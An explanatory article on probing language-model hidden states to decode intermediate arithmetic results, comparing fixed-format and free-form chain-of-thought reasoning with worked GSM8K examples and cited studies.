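# Decoding intermediate results from language models in free-form and fixed-format chain-of-thought reasoning

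## What it means to decode an intermediate result

A language model that solves a problem in steps needs intermediate results to reach its answer. Decoding one means predicting it from the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, rather than reading it from the text the model writes. Most such experiments use reasoning in a fixed format. The models people use write prose, change notation partway through and backtrack, and it is much less certain how far the findings extend to such text.

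Take a school problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much does she earn per day? One solution is a row of equations in brackets:

`<<16-3=13>> <<13-4=9>> <<9*2=18>>`

Another puts the same steps loosely:

> She eats 3 of the 16 eggs, which leaves 13. Four go into the muffins, so she has 9 to sell, and at 2 dollars each that makes 18 dollars a day.

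Each text is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The numbers 13 and 9 are intermediate results because they are needed for the solution but are not what the question asks for. The bracketed version has a fixed format, meaning a prompt, a template or training imposed the layout. In free-form reasoning, the model chooses the layout, wording and order itself.

The brackets come from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems that includes the one about Janet's ducks. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) let the problem writers explain their solutions in their own style, and added bracketed calculations inside the sentences so that a calculator could do the arithmetic. Later researchers made two datasets of 385,000 examples each, GSM8K-Aug, which keeps only the equations, and GSM8K-Aug-NL,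 which keeps the sentences. Because both datasets cover the same questions, *TAC-CoT* (2026), a paper on reasoning with tools, could put the equations back into the prose. *ReGuLaR* (2026) notes that the prose chains are longer.

Without a fixed layout, answers to the same problem can contain different intermediate results. Among the answers to the egg problem printed in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), one includes 13 as an intermediate result, while another adds 3 and 4 first and writes 16 - 7 = 9, so 13 never occurs. A response in *Quiet-STaR* (2024) computes 9 in a single step as 16 - 3 - 4, after writing 3 + 4 + 16 = 23, which it doesn't use. Prose can also contain results that an equation skips. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a ping-pong player scores 4 points in one period and 25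 percent more in the next. Restricted to an equation, the model LaMDA 137B wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6, which doesn't show the 5 points scored in the second period. In prose, it worked out those 5 points and then reached the right total, 9.

### Hidden states and the tools for reading them

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or signs. Below, each number, sign and word of the egg problem counts as one token, which is roughly right. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for that token, called its hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, which appears repeatedly in this literature, the vector has 4,096 entries. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model chooses the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the current position, so the information that makes it write 13 after "16-3="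 must reach the hidden state at "=".

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen label from a hidden state. The linear version multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*, adds a vector *b*, and picks the label with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \,(Wh + b)_k$$

*W* has one row per label. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), for example, decoded values from 0 to 49 out of vectors with 256 entries, so its matrix was 50 by 256 (it left out *b*). To train a probe, researchers freeze the language model, run it over many solved problems, collect the hidden state at a chosen position in each, and attach the value they want to predict. They then adjust *W* and *b* to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a correct label *y* is

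$$-\log\, \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_y$$

where the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) gives this set-up for a single token position and layer. Normally each layer gets its own probe, and the accuracies then show where in the stack the value becomes readable. A probe of this type can name only labels it met in training.

A probe is scored on problems that were kept entirely out of its training data. Hidden states from the same solution resemble each other, so a probe trained on half of a solution's tokens would have an unfair advantage on the other half. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, therefore divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four.

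The logit lens requires no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and passes it through the model's own output layer, which normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. If "13" gets the highest score at "=" in a middle layer, 13 was already the model's leading candidate at that layer. The method will miss a value stored in some other form.

In activation patching, the experimenter changes the model's computation by copying a hidden state from one run into another, then observes the effect on the output. Mehrafarin and Konstas took each hidden state in a chain of thought in turn and substituted it for the last prompt state in a second run, which instructed the model to answer immediately. On average, 17 percent of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent from Qwen 2.5 7B made the second run produce the correct final answer.

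### Where the probe sits relative to the number

An intermediate result is decodable if a probe predicts it on unseen examples much better than suitable baselines do. This definition doesn't specify which position the probe reads, but what a successful prediction shows depends on that position.

| Where the probe looks for 13 | Bracketed equations | Loose prose | What success can support |
|---|---|---|---|
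| Before 13 appears | last token of the question | last token of the question | the model worked ahead of its text |
| At the token just before 13 | "=" | "leaves" | the model is about to write 13 |
| At or after 13 | "13", or the next bracket | "13", or "muffins" | the value is available, perhaps only as a copy |
| 13 never appears | `<<3+4=7>> <<16-7=9>>` | "She uses 7, so 9 remain" | the model computed a value its text lacks |

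If a probe predicts 13 from the last token of the question, the model may have computed 13 before writing any of the solution. The wording of the question may also make 13 easy to guess, or the model may have been trained on this widely available problem. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a text classifier at this position, but to predict correctness rather than a value. It trained small neural-network probes on the state before the first generated token to predict whether a freely written chain would end in a correct answer. Half the chains did, and the probes were right 60 to 76.4 percent of the time. BERT, a text classifier given only the words, scored 1.6 to 7.3 points lower across six pairings of model and dataset. With 1,000 test problems, 1.6 points is about one standard error, so there is little sign that the hidden states added anything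 in the pairing with the smallest gap.

At "=" or "leaves", the model's next token is 13. The last layer at that position must contain some trace of the number for the model to write it, so decoding it from the top layers is almost certain to succeed. It is more useful to find the earliest layer where the value can be read. Mistakes are also informative. If the model is about to write 12, a probe can target either the number it will write or the number it should write, and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes for both.

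Once 13 appears in the text, decoding it is much weaker evidence that the model computed it. At the token "13", even the input to the first layer identifies the number. At the later token "muffins", the model can retrieve it through attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into a layer. The probe would give the same result if someone else had supplied the words "which leaves 13".

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, show how much a probe's accuracy can depend on what the text has already stated. In their task, a language model manages files, some of them locked, and background events flip a lock without announcing its new state. They trained probes to predict each lock's current state from the hidden state just before the model's next reply. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 0.92 to 0.96 right after the text had stated a value and 0.55 to 0.70 five turns later.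 For cases where an odd number of flips had made the last stated value wrong, they measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. The Qwen3-8B probes fell from about 0.9 to between 0.54 and 0.61. Early-layer probes on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell well below 0.5, which means their predictions followed the outdated text.

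The solution through 16 - 7 = 9 poses the opposite problem, because 13 never appears in it. If a probe recovers 13 anyway, the model may have computed it without writing it, or the probe may have done the subtraction itself, since the question contains both 16 and 3 and a powerful enough probe could subtract them. Failing to recover 13 would also show little, because this solution doesn't need it.

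Cleaner evidence comes from models that don't write out the intermediate step. CODI carries out its steps in six internal vectors instead of words, and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found the middle value of a two-step calculation highly decodable across those vectors. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), by Pan, Liang and colleagues, reports a related 2024 result by Bharadwaj, in which the logit lens recovered reasoning steps from the deeper layers even though placeholder characters had replaced them.

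### What a probe has to beat

Accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. The simplest is the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data for Llama 3.1 8B, 83 percent of the hidden states failed to produce the right answer after patching, so a classifier that always predicts "failed" is 83 percent accurate without having learned anything. They therefore reported AUROC. Accuracy can be misleading in the same way for arithmetic, where a few small numbers may account for many of the intermediate results in a dataset.

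An experimenter can test the procedure by shuffling the labels among the training examples and training the probe again. What the probe learns from shuffled labels should not help it on unseen problems, so a score clearly above chance suggests a fault in the experiment.

A control task tests how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked on parts of speech in an older language model, ELMo. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same at each occurrence. "Ducks" might get tag 7 everywhere and "eggs" tag 31. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and remembering its arbitrary tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the difference between the two accuracies:

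$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had about the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3 percent, but reached 92.8 percent on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. The main argument for linear probes is that they have less capacity to learn the task on their own.

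Control tasks are easy to confuse with shuffled labels, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions only random labels on inputs, without distinguishing the two. Unlike shuffled labels, the random tags in a control task are fixed to words, so they carry over to unseen sentences and a probe can score high on them by memory alone. Control tasks need some adapting for intermediate results. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that they suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to anything larger. In the egg problem, for example, the 13 depends on 16 and 3 together, so it is not a property of any single word.

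The comparison that matters most for chains of thought is a classifier that sees only the text. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, decoded the type of reasoning operation, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, from solutions that reasoning models had written (models trained to reason at length before they answer). For Qwen3-8B the hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.937. Word counts alone gave 0.849, and the position of the passage in the solution 0.718. The hidden states do add something, but the words cover about four fifths of the distance from chance. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file task they cover nearly all of it:

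| Predicting the current lock state, Qwen3-8B | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.791 |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 0.775 |
| Rule: repeat the last value in the text | 0.760 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.490 |
| Program that replays the history | 1.000 |

In the last row, a calculator gets 13 from the question every time, which shows a limit on what any such comparison can prove. A hidden state is a function of the text up to that point, so it cannot contain more than a perfect reader could extract from the same text. A probe beating a text classifier therefore suggests that the model has already done some of the computation and stored the result in a form that a simple classifier can read. The evidence is weaker if the text classifier is too simple to compute the result itself, such as one that counts words and cannot subtract.

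### Present and used

Even a probe that beats all of these comparisons shows only that the information is present. Belinkov's central objection to probing is that the probe and the model learn separately, so the probe's success shows a correlation between hidden states and labels but doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes its answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can incidentally learn linguistic features that their task does not require. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), the logit lens recovered intermediate entities from familiar facts at a high and steady rate throughout training, but the model learned to reason with them only later.

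*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a task that requires tracking nested brackets. The probes decoded the depth, meaning the number of open brackets, at the end of each step in a fixed-format trace. On Gemma 2 9B they were right 82.0 percent of the time, but the model solved 0.0 percent of the problems when it wrote its own full chain of thought. This is good evidence that an intermediate result can be present in a model without being used. However, the researchers corrupted traces by putting errors into the depth, which suggests that the clean steps stated it. If so, the probes may have recovered a number that was already in the text.

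Testing whether the model uses a decoded result requires an intervention. In the egg problem, one could replace the hidden states at "13" with those from a run in which Janet eats 4 eggs and the text says 12. If the model then writes 8 instead of 9, it was using what those states held. The conclusion also depends on which run receives the states. Mehrafarin and Konstas moved states into a different run, one without any chain of thought. Some of these states produced the correct answer there even though their own chain had ended in a wrong one, so their original run evidently did not make good use of them.

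All of these methods require the experimenter to know which token to look at. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) sorts the tokens of GSM8K solutions by role, with separate categories for step markers such as "Step 1:", equals signs, and results such as the 13 in "16 - 3 = 13". Solutions written as bracketed equations have an equals sign and a result at every step. In the prose version, "leaves" replaces the equals sign, and another solution might use "so she's down to" or no such phrase. Without the fixed layout, the 13 might be missing from the hidden states, or it might be in a different place or form, in which case the same *W* and *b* may not find it.

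## What probes recover when the format is fixed

With a fixed format, the experimenter knows in advance where each number will appear and can train a probe for exactly that place. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained probes for every token of a short arithmetic solution. Their paper, first posted in December 2024 as *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, examines whether a model has its answer before it starts to write its reasoning or reaches it only by writing.

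The problems are short sets of equations with one-letter variables and single-digit values:

`A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?`

Three solved examples in the prompt show the model the layout, and it then writes:

`A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6`

Here 5 is the intermediate result and 6 is the final answer. The problems have five levels of difficulty, from one calculation at level 1 to three at level 5. Level 4 adds an equation that isn't needed for the answer. Within a level, only the letters, digits and plus or minus signs change, so the token at a given position has the same role in every problem. The eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters solved at least 98 percent of the problems at every level. The ninth, Llama 3.2 3B, dropped to 38 percent at level 5.

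### When each variable becomes decodable

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable. Each probe chose among the ten digits. It learned from 10,000 problems and faced 2,000 new ones. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, few enough for a probe to memorise, so they made sure that no equation occurred in both the training and the test problems. They then looked for the earliest position *t* at which the probe for at least one layer *l* got the variable *v* right more than 90 percent of the time:

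$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t \;:\; \max_l \,\mathrm{acc}(t,l,v) > 0.9\,\}$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the results include these:

| Level and equation | Best accuracy within the question (%) | Best accuracy within the reasoning (%) | First passes 90% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: B=2 | 100 | 100 | the question |
| 3: B=2+3 | 50.5 | 100 | "B=5" |
| 3: A=1+B | 17.9 | 97.4 | "A=6" |
| 4: C=4+5, not needed | 43.7 | 23.7 | never |
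| 5: C=1+2 | 50.6 | 100 | "C=3" |
| 5: B=2+C | 22.6 | 100 | "B=5" |
| 5: A=1+B | 18.1 | 100 | "A=6" |

For every value that must be calculated and contributes to the answer, probe accuracy first passes 90 percent in the equation that writes the value down. At level 3, this happened in the same two equations for all nine models. Token positions show the timing more precisely than the table does. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe for B passes the threshold at position 16 of the output, one token before the model writes the 5 in "B=5" at position 17.

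In Llama 3.2 3B, the best probe for A may only be reading the digit the model is about to write. On level 3 problems, the probe was right 93.2 percent of the time and the model solved 93.15 percent. On level 4 problems, the probe was right 91.7 percent of the time and the model solved 90.9 percent. The probe's labels are the correct values, so a probe that read only the upcoming digit would score about the same as the model. Earlier tokens sometimes contained information beyond that digit. When the model wrote a wrong value for B, the probe had often predicted the correct one a few tokens before.

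It is harder to tell how much the model computes while reading the question. For five of the nine models, the best accuracy for A within the level 3 question is the same 17.8 percent, which is probably the accuracy of always predicting the most common digit. The 50.5 percent for B is well above that, and Qwen 2.5 32B reached 67.4 percent. Kudo and colleagues count these values as not yet computed because they fall short of 90 percent. They may be right, since a probe can narrow down a sum from its parts alone. If an equation starts with "7+", for example, a single-digit result has to be 7, 8 or 9. But accuracy below the threshold doesn't show that the model does nothing until it starts writing.

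An appendix makes this more interesting. With the same model and the same level 3 questions, Kudo and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt so that the model wrote less:

| What the model writes | B, best accuracy within the question (%) | A, best accuracy within the question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all six equations | 50.5 | 17.9 |
| `B=5, A=6` | 69.7 | 34.8 |
| `A=6` | 69.1 | 40.8 |

The question is the same in each row, so the difference must come from the examples before it. Qwen 2.5 7B seems to do more of the computation while reading when the examples indicate that it will have less room for it later. A finding about when a model computes a value may therefore hold only for the layout tested, even among layouts as similar as these.

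When the model wrote only `A=6`, it solved 77.8 percent of the problems, and probe accuracy never passed 90 percent for any value. Kudo and colleagues take this to mean that a model that can't solve a problem doesn't hold its intermediate results in decodable form either. The same experiment helps interpret the result for the unneeded C at level 4. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model skips C because it is unnecessary, but C differs from the other variables both in not being needed for the answer and in never being written. When the output was only `A=6`, B was needed but never written, and probes still recovered it 79.2 percent of the time, so being needed evidently matters whether or not the number appears in the text.

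### Which equations the answer depends on

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which of these hidden states affect the output. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B on pairs of level 3 problems, such as `A=2+B, B=1+3`, where A is 6, and `A=1+B, B=2+4`, where A is 7. They copied the hidden states for one equation, four layers at a time, from the second run into the first and counted how often the output switched to the second problem's value. Patching also relies on the fixed format, because each equation in one run must have a counterpart of the same length at the same position in the other.

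Patching the reasoning often changed the final answer, while patching the question had little effect. Patching "B=2+3" in the reasoning, just before "B=5", also helped change the 5. Patching "B=2+3" in the question did almost nothing, although probes had recovered B there about half the time. Qwen 2.5 7B therefore hardly used whatever it had computed at that point. Patching there had a weak effect in models from other families.

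Patching "B=5" changed the 5 in the next step, "A=1+5", but patching "B=2+3" did not, so the model copies the result it has already written instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the answer depends on it, at least in their controlled setting. The patching supports this for Qwen 2.5 7B. However, the format makes the model copy out every equation right before solving it, so it has little need to look back at the question. The model has no such copy when the reasoning reads "which leaves 13" without repeating "16 - 3".

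### Digits on a circle

Kudo and colleagues trained their probes to predict only the correct value. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Yucheng Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and Mrinmaya Sachan decoded both the digit the model is about to write and the correct digit. They first gave bare three-digit sums such as 327+471 to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, and took the hidden state at the equals sign.

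Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so the next token after "=" is the hundreds digit, and the probes decode only this digit. That is enough for catching mistakes, because the model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of them. But a probe that correctly outputs 7 for 327+471 has recovered only the first digit of the result, 798.

Because errors are so rare, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan put together a special set of 800 sums, about half of them with wrong answers and with the first digits 2 to 9 equally common. They used 560 for training and 240 for testing, and compared four kinds of probe:

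| Probe | Prediction from the hidden state *h* |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$, rounded to a whole number |
| Circular | $\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\; w_2^\top h)$, then $\hat{y} = 10\,\theta / 2\pi$ |
| Logistic | $\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \, w_i^\top h$ |
| MLP, a small neural network | $\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \,(W_2^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^\top h + b_1) + b_2)_i$ |

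Kudo and colleagues call their probe "linear", but it has a row of weights for every digit, which makes it a logistic probe in this table. Linear regression has a single row of weights and treats the digit as a quantity. The function atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the MLP learn curved boundaries with its 512 hidden units.

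Linear regression did badly at every layer. In the last four or five layers, the other probes predicted the digit the model would write with about 92 percent accuracy. To see why, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan plotted the hidden states along the few directions in which they vary most. The digits were mixed together at layer 15, but at layer 25 each digit had its own cluster, and the clusters lay roughly on a circle.

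Suppose digit *k* sits on that circle at the angle $2\pi k/10$. Linear regression measures how far each point lies along one direction, and for a direction at angle $\varphi$ that distance is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{10} - \varphi\right)$$

As *k* goes from 0 to 9, this value rises and falls, so different digits can have the same value. For example, 2 and 8 both give 0.31 when $\varphi = 0$. No choice of *w* and *b* can put these values in order from 0 to 9. The circular probe measures two directions and computes the angle, which is different for every digit. The logistic probe can also distinguish the digits, although it wasn't designed for circular representations. If its weights for digit *i* point towards that digit's place on the circle, the score is $\cos(2\pi(k-i)/10)$, which is highest when *i* equals *k*.

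The circular probe did as well on bare sums as the logistic probe and the MLP with only two sets of weights, which is good evidence for the circle. The failure of linear regression is weaker evidence, because a hidden state has thousands of entries and regression could use directions outside the circle. Regression was also scored strictly, with a prediction of 7.6 for a 7 counted as wrong. It does work for some numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) used it to decode differences and whole numbers from number sequences, and the predictions accounted for nearly all the variation. So the circle describes single digits in Gemma but may not describe numbers in general.

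The probes for the correct digit also reached over 90 percent accuracy on bare sums. This is more surprising because the model got about half of these sums wrong, so a probe that only decoded the digit the model was about to write would be right about half the time.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, MLP probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but the sum was decodable only much deeper in the model, so having the two numbers available wasn't enough for a probe to add them. They suggest that the deeper layers hold partial and noisy information about the correct result, which a trained probe can use better than the model's own output layer does.

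If one probe predicts the digit the model will write and another predicts the correct digit, a disagreement between them signals an error. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan built several such detectors, and one that directly predicts whether the model's digit is right. Most were over 90 percent accurate and some came close to 95 percent, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

### The same probes in worked solutions

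To study chains of thought, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan took GSM8K problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random ones from 100 to 999, and told Gemma to write each step as `<a+b=c>`. The model followed the format in 83 percent of its steps. It got 94.1 percent of those sums right but solved only 29.6 percent of the problems. The other 17 percent of steps were not probed, because the selection included only equations in the required form. Even though the model was given explicit instructions and examples, the results therefore cover only the part of its reasoning that followed the format.

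The final set had 685 steps, one from each response, with a fifth held back for testing. The best layers gave these accuracies:

| What the probe predicts at "=" | Bare sums | Steps in worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| First digit the model writes | about 92% | about 92% (logistic, MLP), 85% (circular) |
| First digit of the true result | over 90% | 80 to 90% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | mostly over 90% | 80 to 90% |
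| The same, with a detector trained on bare sums | | about 85% |

With 137 steps, a fifth of the 685, an accuracy of 85 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences in the right-hand column mean little. How the researchers chose the steps matters more. They took the first wrong equation from each response that contained a mistake, and the first equation from every other response. Correct examples therefore always come from the start of a solution, while wrong ones can come from anywhere. A detector trained on these steps could do fairly well from a step's position in the solution alone.

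Such a shortcut can't explain the last row of the table, where detectors trained on bare sums, with no solutions to learn it from, still reached about 85 percent without retraining. Whatever they detect at the equals sign in `327+471=` is also present when the sum is part of a story about buying flour. However, the prompt for the bare sums also asked for an equation in angle brackets, so the text around the sum changes but the notation right before the probed position stays practically the same.

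Checking only the first digit can also miss errors. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers 2745 when the correct total is 2645, and both numbers begin with 2. When Sun, Stolfo and Sachan judged the best detector by whether the whole number was right, 178 of the 200 steps it flagged were wrong. If about half of the 685 steps contained an error, as their description of the data implies, the detector missed nearly half of the errors. They also asked the model to redo the flagged steps. The most successful wording corrected 11.8 percent of the 178 errors, or 21 steps. So the model rarely uses the information, even when told which step to redo.

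The main results held for subtraction and for Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters that splits numbers differently. Multiplication and division remain untested.

### Depth, truth value and operation type

Ye and colleagues trained three kinds of logistic probe on the hidden state at the last token of a step. One predicted bracket depth. Another predicted whether the final answer would be true or false in PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. The third predicted whether a step in GSM8K used addition, subtraction or multiplication.

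| Model | Bracket depth | Final truth value | Operation type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 81.1% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.0% | 91.7% | 74.2% |

They trained a probe at every layer but report only one accuracy per model and task, so readers can't tell at which layer the information becomes readable.

The probes score well below what one could get by reading the labels from the text. A step in the bracket task states the depth, as in "Seen {, depth 2", and a typical GSM8K step, such as "She makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars", shows the operation with its multiplication sign. The probes therefore measure how much of a written number or sign carries over to the end of the step more than they measure what the model computed. The models also probably didn't write these traces, since the settings allow only 10 new tokens for the bracket and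 logic tasks and 30 for GSM8K, too few for a full solution.

The truth value is different because it concerns the final answer, which the early steps don't state. The probes' accuracies are higher here, but they are almost the same for three quite different models. That could happen if one truth value were much more common in the data and the probes mostly learned which one. Ye and colleagues don't report how often the more common value occurs, so we can't know how much of the 91.7 percent accuracy to credit to the hidden states.

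### What the format supplies

In all these experiments, the fixed format helps the probe, first by giving it a known position. Kudo and colleagues could train a probe for position 16 because that position had the same role in all 12,000 problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* shows how much position matters. Its probes could read the first difference in a number sequence at the 27th token and the final number at the 57th, but failed when the positions were swapped. The failure at token 27 was expected, since the final number normally isn't available to the model until token 57. But by token 57 the model has processed everything needed to compute the first difference, and a probe there still couldn't recover it. A researcher who probed only that token would have concluded that the model didn't represent the first difference.

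The format also supplies an unambiguous label. In Kudo and colleagues' problems, each variable has one correct value throughout the problem. In `<a+b=c>`, a short program can find *a* and *b* and add them. For the loose solution to the egg problem, someone has to decide that "which leaves 13" states a result, that it belongs to 16 - 3, and that "Four go into the muffins" begins the next step. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan needed a language model to turn the word problems into templates, but once Gemma had written its equations, the labels required no further work.

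The fixed format also has only one operation per step, so at the equals sign in `<13-4=9>`, the only result to decode is 9. GSM8K solutions don't always follow this rule, even in Ye and colleagues' examples, where one step reads "Janet sells 16 - 3 - 4 = 9 duck eggs per day". The step is labeled as subtraction, but it contains two subtractions and never writes out the intermediate result, 13. If one of them had been a multiplication, a probe that allows only one operation per step would have had no correct label.

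Finally, at "=" the value is about to be written, and this almost guarantees a high score in the last layers when the target is the model's own output. As *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains, the model's output layer is itself a linear predictor. It has a set of weights $u_i$ for each token *i* in the vocabulary and gives that token the score $u_i^\top h$, where *h* is the last hidden state. (The model rescales *h* first, but the weights can absorb that.) If the model always picks the token with the highest score and the next token is a digit, it writes

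$$\arg\max_i \; u_i^\top h, \qquad i \in \{0, \dots, 9\}$$

This is the formula of the logistic probe with $w_i = u_i$. Copying ten rows from the model's output layer therefore gives a perfect probe for the last layer without any training. The 92 percent in Gemma mainly shows how close a probe can get to those weights with 560 examples. A probe is almost as likely to succeed on the layers just below the top, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives.

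This guarantee doesn't cover the middle layers, or the correct digit when the model is about to write a wrong one. In the worked solutions, Gemma's accuracy rose steeply between layers 15 and 20, which is some evidence of when the result forms.

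## How to compare free-form with fixed-format reasoning

If a probe that decodes 13 at the equals sign in `<16-3=13>` fails on "which leaves 13", the value may be missing, or it may only have changed its place or form. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs two sets of solutions to the same questions, one in each format, and more than one probe. The researcher generates both sets, finds each intermediate result in the free text, labels it, chooses a token to probe and splits the data. Free text can cause errors at every stage.

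### Generating both kinds of trace

The same model answers every question twice, with prompts that differ only in what they ask of the layout. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Their fixed-format prompt required every step to begin with the marker "Step". Their other prompt only told the model to solve the problem and think step by step, and the instruction-tuned version of the model then chose these layouts:

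| Layout the model chose | Share of responses | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on | 64.5% | 4.6 steps |
| Paragraphs with blank lines between them | 11.2% | 5.6 paragraphs |
| Separate lines | 9.2% | 7.6 lines |
| One block of text | 8.9% | 7.7 sentences |
| Numbered list | 6.2% | 4.4 items |

Nearly two thirds of the free-form responses looked much like the fixed-format ones. A probe could get a good average on this set while failing on all the rest, so the probe needs a separate score for each layout.

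Models also don't always produce the format they are asked for. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), six open-weight models asked to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX produced valid output only 55.7 percent of the time. Constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break the format, raised this to 92.2 percent. If a researcher drops the responses that a program can't parse, the rest are no longer a fair sample of the model's reasoning. Dropping those questions from both the free-form and fixed-format sets at least keeps the two comparable, and readers need to know how many questions were dropped.

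### Finding the results in free text

In the egg problem, the first intermediate result is usually 13, the eggs left after breakfast. Prose can hide it in several ways:

| What the text does | Example | Problem for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Spells the value out | "That leaves thirteen." | A search for "13" misses it |
| Merges steps | "16 - 3 - 4 = 9" | There is no 13 to find |
| Skips steps | "She has 9 eggs to sell." | The calculation is missing too |
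| Changes the order | "3 + 4 = 7, and 16 - 7 = 9" | The first result is 7 |
| Repeats the value | "That leaves 13. Of those 13, she bakes with 4." | The second 13 is a copy |

The simplest way to find results is pattern matching, such as taking every number that follows an equals sign. It takes little compute and is easy to check, but it misses results worded in ways nobody anticipated. It can miss even final answers, which come last and often follow a phrase that the prompt prescribes. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) extracted answers in three ways from what they describe as identical GSM8K reasoning by Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was 66.2 percent when they searched for a phrase such as "answer is:", 74.7 percent when a larger model read the text, and 77.9 percent when Llama 3 restated its answer under a format constraint.

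The second and third methods might also correct some answers, but that probably explains little of the gap. Across nine versions of the prompt, the phrase search's scores had a standard deviation of 9.5 points, compared with 0.6 and 1.3 for the other two. The prompt evidently affected how often the model used the expected phrase, but had little effect on how well it reasoned. Intermediate results don't even have a prescribed phrase to search for.

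Errors that affect one format more than the other distort a comparison of formats the most. Lee and colleagues found that pattern matching kept missing correct answers to math problems when the answers were written in different markup, even after algebra software had put the expressions into a standard form. This made structured output look worse than it was, so they had another model judge the answers instead.

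A second method splits the text at paragraph breaks, line breaks or the ends of sentences. Sun and colleagues did this for responses without step markers, and *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) splits the output of reasoning models at blank lines before another model classifies the pieces. These boundaries are easy to detect, but they don't show whether a piece contains a result, or which one. The pieces also differ in size. Responses in one block average 7.7 sentences and responses with markers average 4.6 steps, so the third sentence will often come earlier in the solution than "Step 3".

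Rules can also label tokens by role. Besides its "result" category, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* has a "quantity" category for numbers attached to something counted, such as the 3 in "3 eggs". The 13 in "16 - 3 = 13 eggs remain" fits both, so the rules need an order of priority. The phrase "which leaves 13 eggs" has no equation, so simple rules would probably label the 13 a quantity, like the 16 given in the question. The "result" category would then contain mostly results from equations, even in free-form text.

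The most flexible method is annotation by another model. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro group free-form reasoning into steps without changing its words or their order, then mark which earlier steps each step depends on. Such an annotator can identify "thirteen" as the result of 16 - 3. But it can also add a 13 that isn't in the text, or tidy up a confused solution.

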